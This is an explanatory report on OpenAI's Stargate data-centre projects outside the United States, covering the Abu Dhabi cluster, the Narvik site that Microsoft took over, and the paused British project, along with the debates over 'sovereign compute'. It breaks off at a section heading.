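# OpenAI's Stargate projects outside the United States and the people who lead them

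## What OpenAI for Countries offers, and what "sovereign compute" can mean

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began the programme in the United States in January 2025, and since May of that year it has announced Stargate projects abroad through a scheme called OpenAI for Countries. Local companies build most of these sites and usually own them, and host governments back them in different ways. Nearly everyone involved calls the result "sovereign" compute. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house and power them. By late 2026, builders were still at work in Abu Dhabi under threat from Iran, Microsoft had taken the Norwegian capacity that OpenAI had planned to use, and OpenAI had paused its project in Britain.

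### From Abilene to other countries

OpenAI announced the American programme with President Donald Trump and two partners, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It promised to secure 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in the United States by 2029. Developers size data centres by the electrical power they can draw, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company had passed 10 GW by April 2026 and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Secured capacity can include sites where nothing has been built, so the figure does not show how many machines were running.

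OpenAI (2025) published *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* on 7 May 2025, while work on the first American Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was under way. The company wrote that many governments had asked for help with similar infrastructure and wanted "their own Stargates". It offered to help build data centres inside each partner country, which would support the sovereignty of the country's data and let local industries use that data to adapt AI. Citizens would get a version of ChatGPT fitted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services. OpenAI would keep developing safety and security controls for its models, including the physical security of the data centres, and the two sides would raise a national start-up fund from local money and OpenAI's own. The partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate as a whole, and so in what OpenAI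 called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate all of this with the US government.

The announcement includes no sums, so OpenAI could make very different agreements with different countries. The first was for a data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Iceland offered data instead of capital, in an agreement on preserving its language.

The programme's first goal was to "pursue" ten projects with countries or regions, which is a low bar. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), found 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a computing investment outside Stargate. The programme therefore had well over ten agreements but roughly ten Stargate projects, and the British and Norwegian ones were already in doubt.

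### The people in charge at OpenAI

George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, heads the programme from London. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, announced the appointment on 16 December 2025. By 21 January 2026 Osborne was writing for the company as its Head of OpenAI for Countries, in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). He still held the post on 7 December 2026, when he spoke at the Gitex technology summit in Dubai. Al Bayan's *الإمارات لاعب رئيسي في المشهد العالمي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that at the summit he described the work with Abu Dhabi's government as the programme's first model and perhaps its most comprehensive.

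Two other executives have argued publicly for building. Chris Lehane was chief global affairs officer in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, and OpenAI publishes its announcements about the programme under the heading "Global Affairs". Jason Kwon was chief strategy officer when the programme began, and that month he set out the argument for it to an audience of Asian and Gulf officials and executives.

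### Who does what, and how far along it is

A Stargate project abroad involves at least six roles, and one company can fill several of them. The builder constructs the site. The owner holds the buildings or the machines and takes the loss if they stand idle, while the operator runs them and controls access day to day. The chip supplier is usually Nvidia, an American company that designs most of the GPUs (the chips that do the calculations for AI models). The offtaker is the customer that contracts to use and pay for the capacity. The host government may contribute land, permits, power or money, or become a customer itself.

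At Abilene, the roles are divided among companies. OpenAI is the customer, and it trained its GPT-5.5 model there on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's hardware. Nscale, a British company, takes on more of the roles itself. It owns and operates data centres and rents out their GPUs, a business the industry calls a neocloud. Abroad, OpenAI has mostly sought to be the offtaker. This gives it a great deal of influence over whether a site goes ahead, because the owner needs a paying customer, but leaves most of the construction risk with others.

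Projects also pass through stages that headlines often conflate. An announcement commits nobody, and a signed memorandum of understanding usually doesn't bind either side to build or buy. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced a memorandum with Chile on training civil servants and helping start-ups, with support from a US Commerce Department export programme. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is non-binding and sets no investment. The details are to come later.

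An offtake contract, by contrast, obliges the customer to pay. The owner can borrow against several years of promised income to buy chips. Without a contract, the owner or a lender takes the risk that no customer will appear. A signed contract does not guarantee that the machines will run, because the site still needs a grid connection and, in many countries, a US export licence for the chips. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Kazakhstan faced long delays in obtaining its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia's products.

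Comparing projects is harder than it should be, because some companies announce megawatts and others announce GPUs. The Norwegian plan gave both: 230 MW for 100,000 GPUs. Dividing one by the other gives 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, which has to cover the chip along with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The British plan, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*, described it, was for 8,000 GPUs in the north-east of England, growing to 31,000. At the Norwegian rate:

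- 8,000 GPUs × 2.3 kW = about 18 MW
- 31,000 GPUs × 2.3 kW = about 71 MW

These figures are rough because chip generations differ in how much power they draw, and a developer may not fill a site's power allowance with the GPUs it announces. Even if the rate were too low by half, Britain's full 31,000 GPUs would draw only about one per cent of the 10 GW that OpenAI set out to secure in the United States.

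### Four questions about "sovereign compute"

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did much to popularize the phrase "sovereign AI." Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own. Meinhardt and colleagues count Huang and Nvidia among the term's main promoters and beneficiaries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. Speakers have since used "sovereign" for almost any arrangement with a local element.

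In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) propose a more careful scheme with three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the firms that supply the chips. They applied it to nine cloud providers with roughly 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training models.

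Public clouds rent to many customers, but a Stargate site may have only one, so the scheme needs to be extended. Four questions are enough to cover the subject.

One test of sovereign compute is **where the machines are located**. This is the easiest test to pass, and most announcements lead with it. Having the machines in the country lets a hospital or ministry keep its records there, and puts the building within reach of local inspectors and courts. On this test alone, any data centre in the country counts as sovereign, even a foreign company's.

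**Who owns and runs them?** The United States can require its companies to hand over data held abroad, so the operator's nationality matters as well as the data's location. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology, an arrangement meant to protect data from such demands. Only European residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but Amazon owns all of it, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection to be narrower.

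Neither the location nor the ownership of the chips determines who is entitled to use them. A domestic company could own every chip in a data centre but have sold all the capacity to a foreign customer for years ahead. Local universities and firms would then get nothing from it unless the contract or the government had reserved them a share. The three levels of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu don't cover this question, which may be the most practical one for a project with a single large customer.

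**Whose government can cut off the chips or the service?** A country that does well on the first three can still fail here. Nvidia needs US government permission to ship advanced chips to many buyers, and a provider of AI models can withdraw them or be ordered to. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. That promise is useful, but by making it the companies also admit that such an order is possible.

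Some lawmakers have begun to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements on European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* explains.

### The case for going through OpenAI, and the case against

OpenAI's leaders have made their argument in pieces, in the launch announcement and in Kwon's remarks at a forum in Malaysia three weeks later, which Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, reported. Put together, it runs as follows:

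1. AI infrastructure will be the backbone of economic growth and national development. "Infrastructure is destiny," in Kwon's words.
2. A data centre inside the country lets it keep its data there and adapt AI to its own needs.
3. Creating a home-grown competitor to the leading AI companies costs too much for most countries.
4. The alternative to AI built on "democratic" lines is an authoritarian version that helps governments gather power.
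5. A country therefore does best to host OpenAI's technology and decide for itself what to do with it. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," Kwon said.

The first premise is a forecast that OpenAI's executives also apply at home. Lehane warned in November 2026 that a moratorium on American data centres could make the United States lose its lead over China. Critics largely accept the second premise. Meinhardt and colleagues grant that most sovereignty packages sold by American companies help keep important data in the buyer's country, and that many give local developers their first real access to GPUs. The fourth premise fits poorly with the programme's history, since its first major Stargate partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI answers that working with such governments can make them more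 liberal, but this is a hope that is hard to test.

The main objection is that a data centre running an American company's models on American chips passes the first of the four questions but can fail the other three. OpenAI sells access to its models and does not let customers inspect or modify the underlying systems, so the steering Kwon offers is limited to customisation. Meinhardt and colleagues add that OpenAI's closeness to the US government could tie partner countries to American interests, with no practical way out if OpenAI became their only source of the most advanced AI. Switching to another large supplier would not help much, because the strongest rivals are American too. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty myth making in the AI race* calls this kind of business "sovereignty as a service", and others have called it "sovereignty washing".

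Kwon's reply is the third premise, that few countries could pay for a competitor of their own, so complete independence was never on offer to them. This is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't rule out the cheaper option of downloading a model that its developer has made public and running it on machines the country controls. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42 and Kwon's fellow panellist in Malaysia, recommended open models for particular jobs, such as government services, where other options cost too much. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said. Such a country would still depend on Nvidia for chips, but no supplier could withdraw the model from it.

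Osborne's version of the reply, which he gave in Dubai, is that governments make the rules for AI and private companies do not. The headline on Cabral (2026), in *Gitex 2026*, was that governments and "not Sam Altman" (OpenAI's chief executive) are in charge. That is true once a data centre exists, because the host government can tax it, inspect it and regulate what it does. The government has much less power over a company that has yet to build or sign. When OpenAI paused the British project in April 2026, it said that it would go ahead once regulation and the cost of energy allowed. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the decision as an example of dependence. Britain lost no working service, since the project was still only a plan, but it had no way to make OpenAI continue.

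## Stargate UAE: G42, Abu Dhabi's rulers and Washington

Abu Dhabi has more to bargain with than Britain, which could do little when OpenAI paused its UK project. It has money to invest in the United States, energy for large data centres, and a ruling family that controls the company doing the building. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5 GW "UAE-US AI Campus" in Abu Dhabi. The following week OpenAI announced a 1 GW cluster in the emirate in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and said it expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026.

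### The plan and the companies

Stargate UAE is one gigawatt, a fifth of the planned campus. A September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put its cost at $30 billion. Officials and companies variously use "first phase" to mean the whole gigawatt, the first 200 MW of it or, in one official account, 500 MW.

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is developing the Stargate site. G42 says that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Nvidia supplies the GPUs. OpenAI also lists SoftBank and the networking equipment maker Cisco as partners, without explaining what either contributes. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how much of the gigawatt it would pay for or for how many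 years, so it is unclear whether G42 has the kind of long offtake contract that a lender would want.

### Who is in charge

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan has the most authority over the project. He controls G42, which is building it, and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Nagraj (2025), in *ChatGPT-designed part of Sheikh Tahnoon's home hailed as AI becomes 'new lifestyle'*, also identifies him as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) quotes him as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. This concentration of authority probably speeds up decisions, but it also suggests that G42 faces little independent scrutiny at home.

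As of October 2026, Peng Xiao was G42's group chief executive. According to Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's biography of him, *Peng Xiao*, he is responsible for the group's business and investment strategies and sits on the council that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. Hassan Al Naqbi was chief executive of Khazna in October 2025, when he described the construction work at a technology exhibition in Dubai.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak is connected to the project through Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42. He was its managing director and group chief executive in December 2025. He also chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, a government body, and travelled to Washington in that role in June 2026. He met Vice President JD Vance and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce there, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). He has made the most specific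 public promise about when the first part of the project will be ready, though he doesn't run the construction.

### Chips in return for investment and distance from China

According to Reuters, the UAE gained access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. OpenAI called this "dual investments" but did not say how much the UAE would invest. The UAE had already committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, in energy, manufacturing and technology as well as AI. It is unclear how much of that will go to Stargate sites. Al Mubarak said in June 2026 that the UAE was exceeding the commitments it had made a year earlier.

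G42's links to China had troubled Washington for some time. In November 2023 the *New York Times* published allegations about them, and Xiao responded that he had not finished reading the story (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). G42 later dropped its Chinese hardware suppliers as part of a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, according to AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026). The Stargate bargain therefore extended a change G42 had already begun.

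The Commerce Department also announced that the campus's compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The two governments are to work together on identity checks for customers, and the UAE promised strict measures to keep chips, or access to them, from reaching anyone Washington has not approved.

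Some of those in the United States most worried about China objected to these terms on national security grounds, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States", as Schwartz reported. Sacks was still defending the partnership in January 2026, when he appeared with Xiao in Davos and called G42 a critical partner. That account comes from a press release, AAP's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (2026), so it is good evidence of the White House's support but weak evidence of how strong the objections were.

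The clearest public figure for the chips dates from November 2025, six months after the campus announcement, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to Kamel in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. The UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips at the time, Al Mubarak said.

Though large by most countries' standards, the licence covers only a small part of the plan. At the Norwegian project's rate of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, 35,000 GPUs would draw about 80 MW, or about 160 MW if the department was counting GB300 units that hold two GPUs each. Either way, they would not fill the first 200 MW, and a full gigawatt at the same rate has room for roughly 430,000 GPUs. Oracle or another American operator might narrow the gap by bringing in chips under its own licence. But if Washington keeps approving chips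 in batches of this size, it will have many chances to reconsider the bargain before the cluster is full.

### Is the first 200 MW running?

The target has moved within 2026, and the public statements do not all agree:

- In October 2025 G42 said that construction was on course for "the planned 2026 delivery". At the exhibition in Dubai, Al Naqbi gave 18 to 24 months for building the "first operational campus", which would mean some time between April and October 2027. He expected the whole cluster within three years. Both statements appear in The National's *Stargate UAE progress*.
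- In December 2025 Al Mubarak said the first 200 MW would be ready "at some point in the third quarter of next year". More than 5,000 people were working on the site, and they had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.
- In June 2026 the state news agency, WAM, reported that the campus's first phase should be operational "before the end of this year". It gave the capacity as 500 MW.
- In late October 2026 G42 still expected 200 MW to start during the year but had given no date.
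- On 17 November 2026 the first 200 MW was still only "supposed to be live this year", in the words of a press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026).

The first 200 MW was therefore probably not running in early December 2026. It had not opened by the end of the third quarter, the date Al Mubarak gave, and no start appears to have been announced since. OpenAI originally promised only that it would start in 2026, so a start in the last weeks of December would still meet that promise.

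WAM's figure of 500 MW is harder to explain. The agency was describing the whole campus, so it may have included capacity for other customers, but it gave no breakdown. Al Naqbi may also have meant more than the first 200 MW when he gave his longer estimate. Builders had made a good deal of progress before the war began. By October 2025 Khazna had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, and the first mechanical systems had reached the site.

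### The Iran war and the redesign

The war started in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April they released a video with a map purportedly showing the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex, whose location had not previously been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had targeted it during the war.

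Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising the plan for the full 5 GW. Four of its six sources said the single campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountain ranges in Ras Al Khaimah in the north and Fujairah in the north-east. Other sources described missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

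Stargate UAE itself would stay where it is. Two people told Reuters that they expected the first phase to continue with some added protection from air attack, and that the dispersal would affect the rest of the project. The builders would then be finishing the one part of the campus whose location Iran has already publicised. Dispersal would also make it harder to train one very large model, because the chips would be farther apart, but the data centres could still answer users' questions perfectly well.

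G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. It added that the project's "specifics are subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards, which is consistent with nearly everything the sources described. OpenAI said it was making good progress, while Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond. All six sources were anonymous, but they included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing. The redesign is best treated as a serious proposal that the government has not confirmed.

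### Finding the power

The developers have to supply the campus with electricity as well as defend it. At full capacity it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Most of that would come from the later phases. Five gigawatts running continuously would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt would use about 9, or a twentieth of current demand by Zanon's measure, and the first 200 MW about one per cent.

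The national system should therefore be able to supply the first stage, provided that the site has its grid connection. The full campus would be harder to supply, because the country would have to add a lot of generation while demand from other customers also grew. The plan is to combine nuclear, solar and gas power, since data centres run through the night and solar panels would need storage or support from the other two sources. A dispersed network would also need large connections and backup supplies in several places instead of one.

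Xiao presents energy as a reason to build in the UAE. In remarks reported by Aletihad (2026), he listed the power needs of data centres among the concerns behind calls for a pause in AI. He argued that a pause would be a mistake because countries outside the American alliance would carry on. He said the United States was "fortunate to have partners like the UAE, which has reliable, affordable energy" and good connections to much of the Global South. He is right that extra capacity abroad could relieve pressure on American grids, but the reliability of the UAE's supply now depends partly on the war.

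### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi made commercial agreements without waiting for the cluster. On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince and chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council. Four agreements followed. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) recounts them, and Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) describes their main terms.

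The agreement with the government concerns permits and certificates. Officials are converting a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and OpenAI's models then help them check applications against the rules. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and a human official makes the final decision. The Department of Government Enablement leads the work, and a first pilot, with the emirate's food safety authority, already covers food imports. The models run on GPUs in data centres inside the UAE through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. (Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests.)

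Mubadala signed a second agreement, with OpenAI and the G42 subsidiary Inception42, to use AI to analyse investments and assess their risks. Inception42 and OpenAI also made a five-year deal to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The remaining agreement covered energy. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

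The food-import pilot is the most concrete "sovereign" service in the project so far, but it probably doesn't depend on Stargate UAE. It was operating while the cluster was, as far as the public record shows, still under construction, and checking permits takes far fewer chips than the cluster would hold. Demand may grow quickly, since the federal government announced in April 2026 that it wanted AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. But a much smaller data centre could meet that kind of need, so the case for building a gigawatt of capacity rests mainly on customers abroad.

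### How sovereign is it?

Stargate UAE meets the location test, which has some practical value under the November agreement because the government's permit checks run on machines inside the country. Ownership is more divided, since G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the site, but American companies will operate it. G42's role as builder therefore does not protect the data from American legal demands.

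The UAE's position is weaker on guaranteed access. According to the American government, the campus is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with no share set aside for Emirati universities or firms. They can buy services from those providers, or from Inception42 under its five-year deal with OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, has said that the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

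Washington can also restrict the supply of chips, and it helps decide who may use them. Abu Dhabi has some leverage, since it could slow its investments in the United States, and American companies would lose a large site if the partnership failed. That makes a sudden cut-off less likely than it would be for a poorer partner. But this leverage does not give the UAE another source of comparable chips, especially after its promise to reduce its AI ties with China.

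Kiril Evtimov described open models as "probably as sovereign as it will get". No supplier can withdraw them, but OpenAI could withdraw its most capable models even when they run on GPUs in the UAE. If it did, the country would still have Jais, an Arabic language model that G42 launched.

Xiao's own ambition is more about trade than self-sufficiency. At the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, he argued that the UAE had an opportunity to become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). The headline of Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة إلى تصدير الذكاء* (2026) presented the change as already under way. Xiao said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes pointed out that this is an estimate of potential reach. G42 has named no overseas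 customers and published no forecast of export revenue, and the government has set no target for replacing energy exports with AI.

The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because Abu Dhabi owns the oil it sells. Under the campus's present terms, American companies would provide most of the AI services and deal directly with customers, so the exporter would often be OpenAI. The UAE would earn money from land, electricity and buildings, and from whatever G42 can sell alongside its partners, which could still be a very good business.

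## Stargate Norway and Stargate UK: Nscale, Aker and the missing OpenAI contract

Nscale, the company behind OpenAI's two European projects, is a London neocloud that has used that name only since May 2024. It planned Stargate sites near Narvik, in northern Norway, and in the north-east of England. Unlike Abu Dhabi, which has the money to start building before every customer has signed, Nscale had to find the customer first. OpenAI never signed a contract for the Norwegian capacity, and in April 2026 it paused the British project.

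### The companies and the people who run them

Josh Payne founded Nscale and was still its chief executive in May 2026. The company began as an offshoot of Arkon Energy, an Australian firm, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Payne has presented it as a European rival to the American cloud companies. After a $1.1 billion funding round in autumn 2025, he said, "Europe needs a hyperscaler, and Nscale is rising to the challenge" (Computer Weekly, *AI infrastucture provider Nscale secures 11bn in series B funding*). When he launched the Norwegian project, he called "sovereign, scalable and sustainable infrastructure" essential to staying competitive but didn't explain what would make it sovereign.

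His partner in Norway was Aker, an industrial investment company founded in 1841, with interests in oil, software and seafood. Its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke, controls the company that owns most of Aker's shares, so he makes the final decision on its investments. Aker's announcements about Narvik quote its president and chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, not Røkke. Eriksen talks about energy more than jurisdiction. In July 2025, he said that Norway had used its hydropower to make aluminium and fertiliser, and that AI was part of "the next wave of value creation".

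Kristian Røkke, the chairman's son, made the European argument for Aker. When he became head of the two companies' joint venture in October 2025, he spoke of "sovereign AI infrastructure" and a growing need for compute "for European AI".

In March 2026 Nscale announced that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, would join its board. Clegg had served in the same cabinet as George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI paused the British project a month after the announcement.

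### What the partners promised in Narvik

OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. They planned 230 MW of capacity at Kvandal, just outside Narvik, and hoped to add another 290 MW. They aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build the data centre, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with the option to take more capacity later. This expressed interest but did not oblige OpenAI to pay for anything.

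Narvik's attraction was cheap electricity. The region has a lot of hydropower, little local demand and limited capacity on the power lines out, so prices stay well below the European average. The partners promised to offer the waste heat to local businesses and to work on priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers.

Aker (2025) disclosed that the partners had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, out of a planned 230 MW. At the plan's rate of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, that is enough power for about 8,700 of the planned 100,000 GPUs. If costs rose in proportion, the full 230 MW would need about $11.5 billion. The partners' equity, split equally, covered only a little over $250 million of the first phase, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, presumably from lenders. Aker said that Kvandal could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured", so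 the rest of the project depended on a contract that OpenAI had not yet signed.

### Microsoft takes the capacity

Microsoft signed first, with a five-year deal at Narvik in September 2025 worth $6.2 billion. When the joint venture formally began work the next month, Aker (2025) described the Microsoft agreement as the venture's anchor, "alongside the Stargate Norway project with OpenAI". In its third-quarter results that November, Aker (2025) listed OpenAI and Microsoft together as "major customers", so an investor could easily have concluded that both had signed.

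OpenAI's lack of a contract at Stargate Norway became public on 15 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent 30,000 more GPUs at the campus, of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, and that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale without reaching an agreement. Delivery is to start in 2027. Aker's *First Quarter Results 2026* (2026) lists the Microsoft contract as a replacement for a letter of intent with OpenAI and describes the first 230 MW as "fully contracted".

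OpenAI said it would rent capacity there through Microsoft instead, so its models may still run in Narvik. Microsoft owes Nscale the rent whether or not OpenAI uses the machines, and Microsoft decides what else to run on them. OpenAI avoids a long contract with a young company that has not finished the site. The change also suits Nscale, because lenders regard Microsoft as a much safer payer than OpenAI. On 11 May, less than four weeks after the deal became public, Nscale (2026) announced that five lenders had committed $790 million to the Narvik site. The terms also allow for another $790 million, still uncommitted, for a further 115 MW.

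### Aker's stake and the building work

In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for more shares in Nscale and put in $350 million in cash. Nscale took full ownership of the site. Aker (2026) expected the whole transaction to raise its holding in Nscale from 9.3% to about 23.9%, counting all the shares Nscale might yet have to issue, and to make it the largest shareholder. Kristian Røkke stepped down as chief executive of the joint venture and became an adviser, while Eriksen serves as vice chair of Nscale's board.

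Aker (2026) completed its part of the exchange on 27 March, before the public learned that Microsoft was replacing OpenAI. The exchange had already been lucrative on paper. The funding round valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, and Aker's stake, at 32 billion kroner, became its second-largest asset. But Aker, which once had an equal share in a data centre in Norway, now has a minority share in a global company with much of its future business in the United States.

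The partners will miss their original target of 100,000 GPUs at Narvik by the end of 2026. Nscale's Scandinavian business, which Stian Jenssen heads, is due to have the first data centre there ready in 2027, according to Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*. The contractor Hent has agreements for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW, less than half of what Nscale has sold. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported in September that work had begun and that Hent planned to finish in 2027. The article still described OpenAI as the customer, although Microsoft had replaced it five months earlier.

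In September, Norway's energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale that it could be fined for starting construction without submitting a required analysis of how others might use the surplus heat, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports. The project's launch announcement had offered that heat to local businesses. Narvik's councillors agreed to a study of seawater cooling on condition that Nscale document the effects on marine life. They also asked the company to replace a wood where people play and walk if the work damages it, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*.

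Reports of a fire and leaking cooling systems at an Nscale site in Norway concern the company's Glomfjord data centre, not Stargate Norway. According to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), the Glomfjord site is about six months behind schedule.

### Britain: a memorandum, a plan and a pause

The British project began with a memorandum of understanding that Peter Kyle, then the UK government's technology secretary, and Sam Altman signed in July 2025. It covered exploring Britain's infrastructure priorities and speeding up the use of AI. OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia then announced Stargate UK on 16 September.

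OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. This wording is even weaker than that used for Norway. Nscale would spread the GPUs over several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. But OpenAI was unusually clear about what the compute was for. Its models would run in Britain for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance, research and national security.

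The first quarter ended without an announced contract, and in April OpenAI paused the project. It blamed energy costs and regulation, and left open the possibility of returning when both had improved. The project does not appear to have restarted by early December 2026.

The complaint about energy is plausible in Britain, where industrial electricity is among the most expensive in Europe and a data centre uses it day and night. But it cannot explain why OpenAI also did not sign in Norway, since Altman had said that Narvik met his conditions for a European Stargate, the first of which was "clean, affordable energy". OpenAI restraining its spending before a share listing could explain both decisions. A company about to open its accounts to investors has good reason to avoid long payment obligations, especially to suppliers that have built little so far.

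The evidence for this is circumstantial, and OpenAI was not cutting back everywhere. By its own count, it added more than 3 GW of capacity in the United States in the three months to April 2026, about forty times what the full British plan would have drawn. It seems to have become more selective about where it made commitments and to whom. British energy prices probably counted against the project, but since OpenAI had also let Narvik go, it might well have paused Stargate UK even with cheaper power.

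### What the two governments gave

The British government's contribution was mostly political. Ministers signed the memorandum and supported the launch, and the government placed Cobalt Park in an AI Growth Zone, where it promises faster planning decisions and help with access to power. These measures make a site easier to build, but they did not make the government a customer, and the memorandum did not require OpenAI to become one.

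The Norwegian government supported its project less publicly. At the launch OpenAI had no agreement with the government to announce, and said only that it would talk to officials about Norway's "sovereign AI goals". The clearest state backing came later, from Export Finance Norway (Eksfin), a state lender that is one of the five institutions behind the $790 million. Nscale has not said how much of that Eksfin is lending. The financing came after the Microsoft contract, so the Norwegian state was helping to finance a data centre for an American cloud company. That was a safer use of public money than lending against OpenAI's letter of intent, but it had less to do with sovereignty.

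Norway's other advantage, cheap hydropower, owes more to geography than to the present government, and is limited. Nscale has asked for up to a gigawatt for another site, at Hemnes, but the queue for grid connections is already full. Valle reports that other applicants would have to drop out first.

### Loughton and Nscale's other customers

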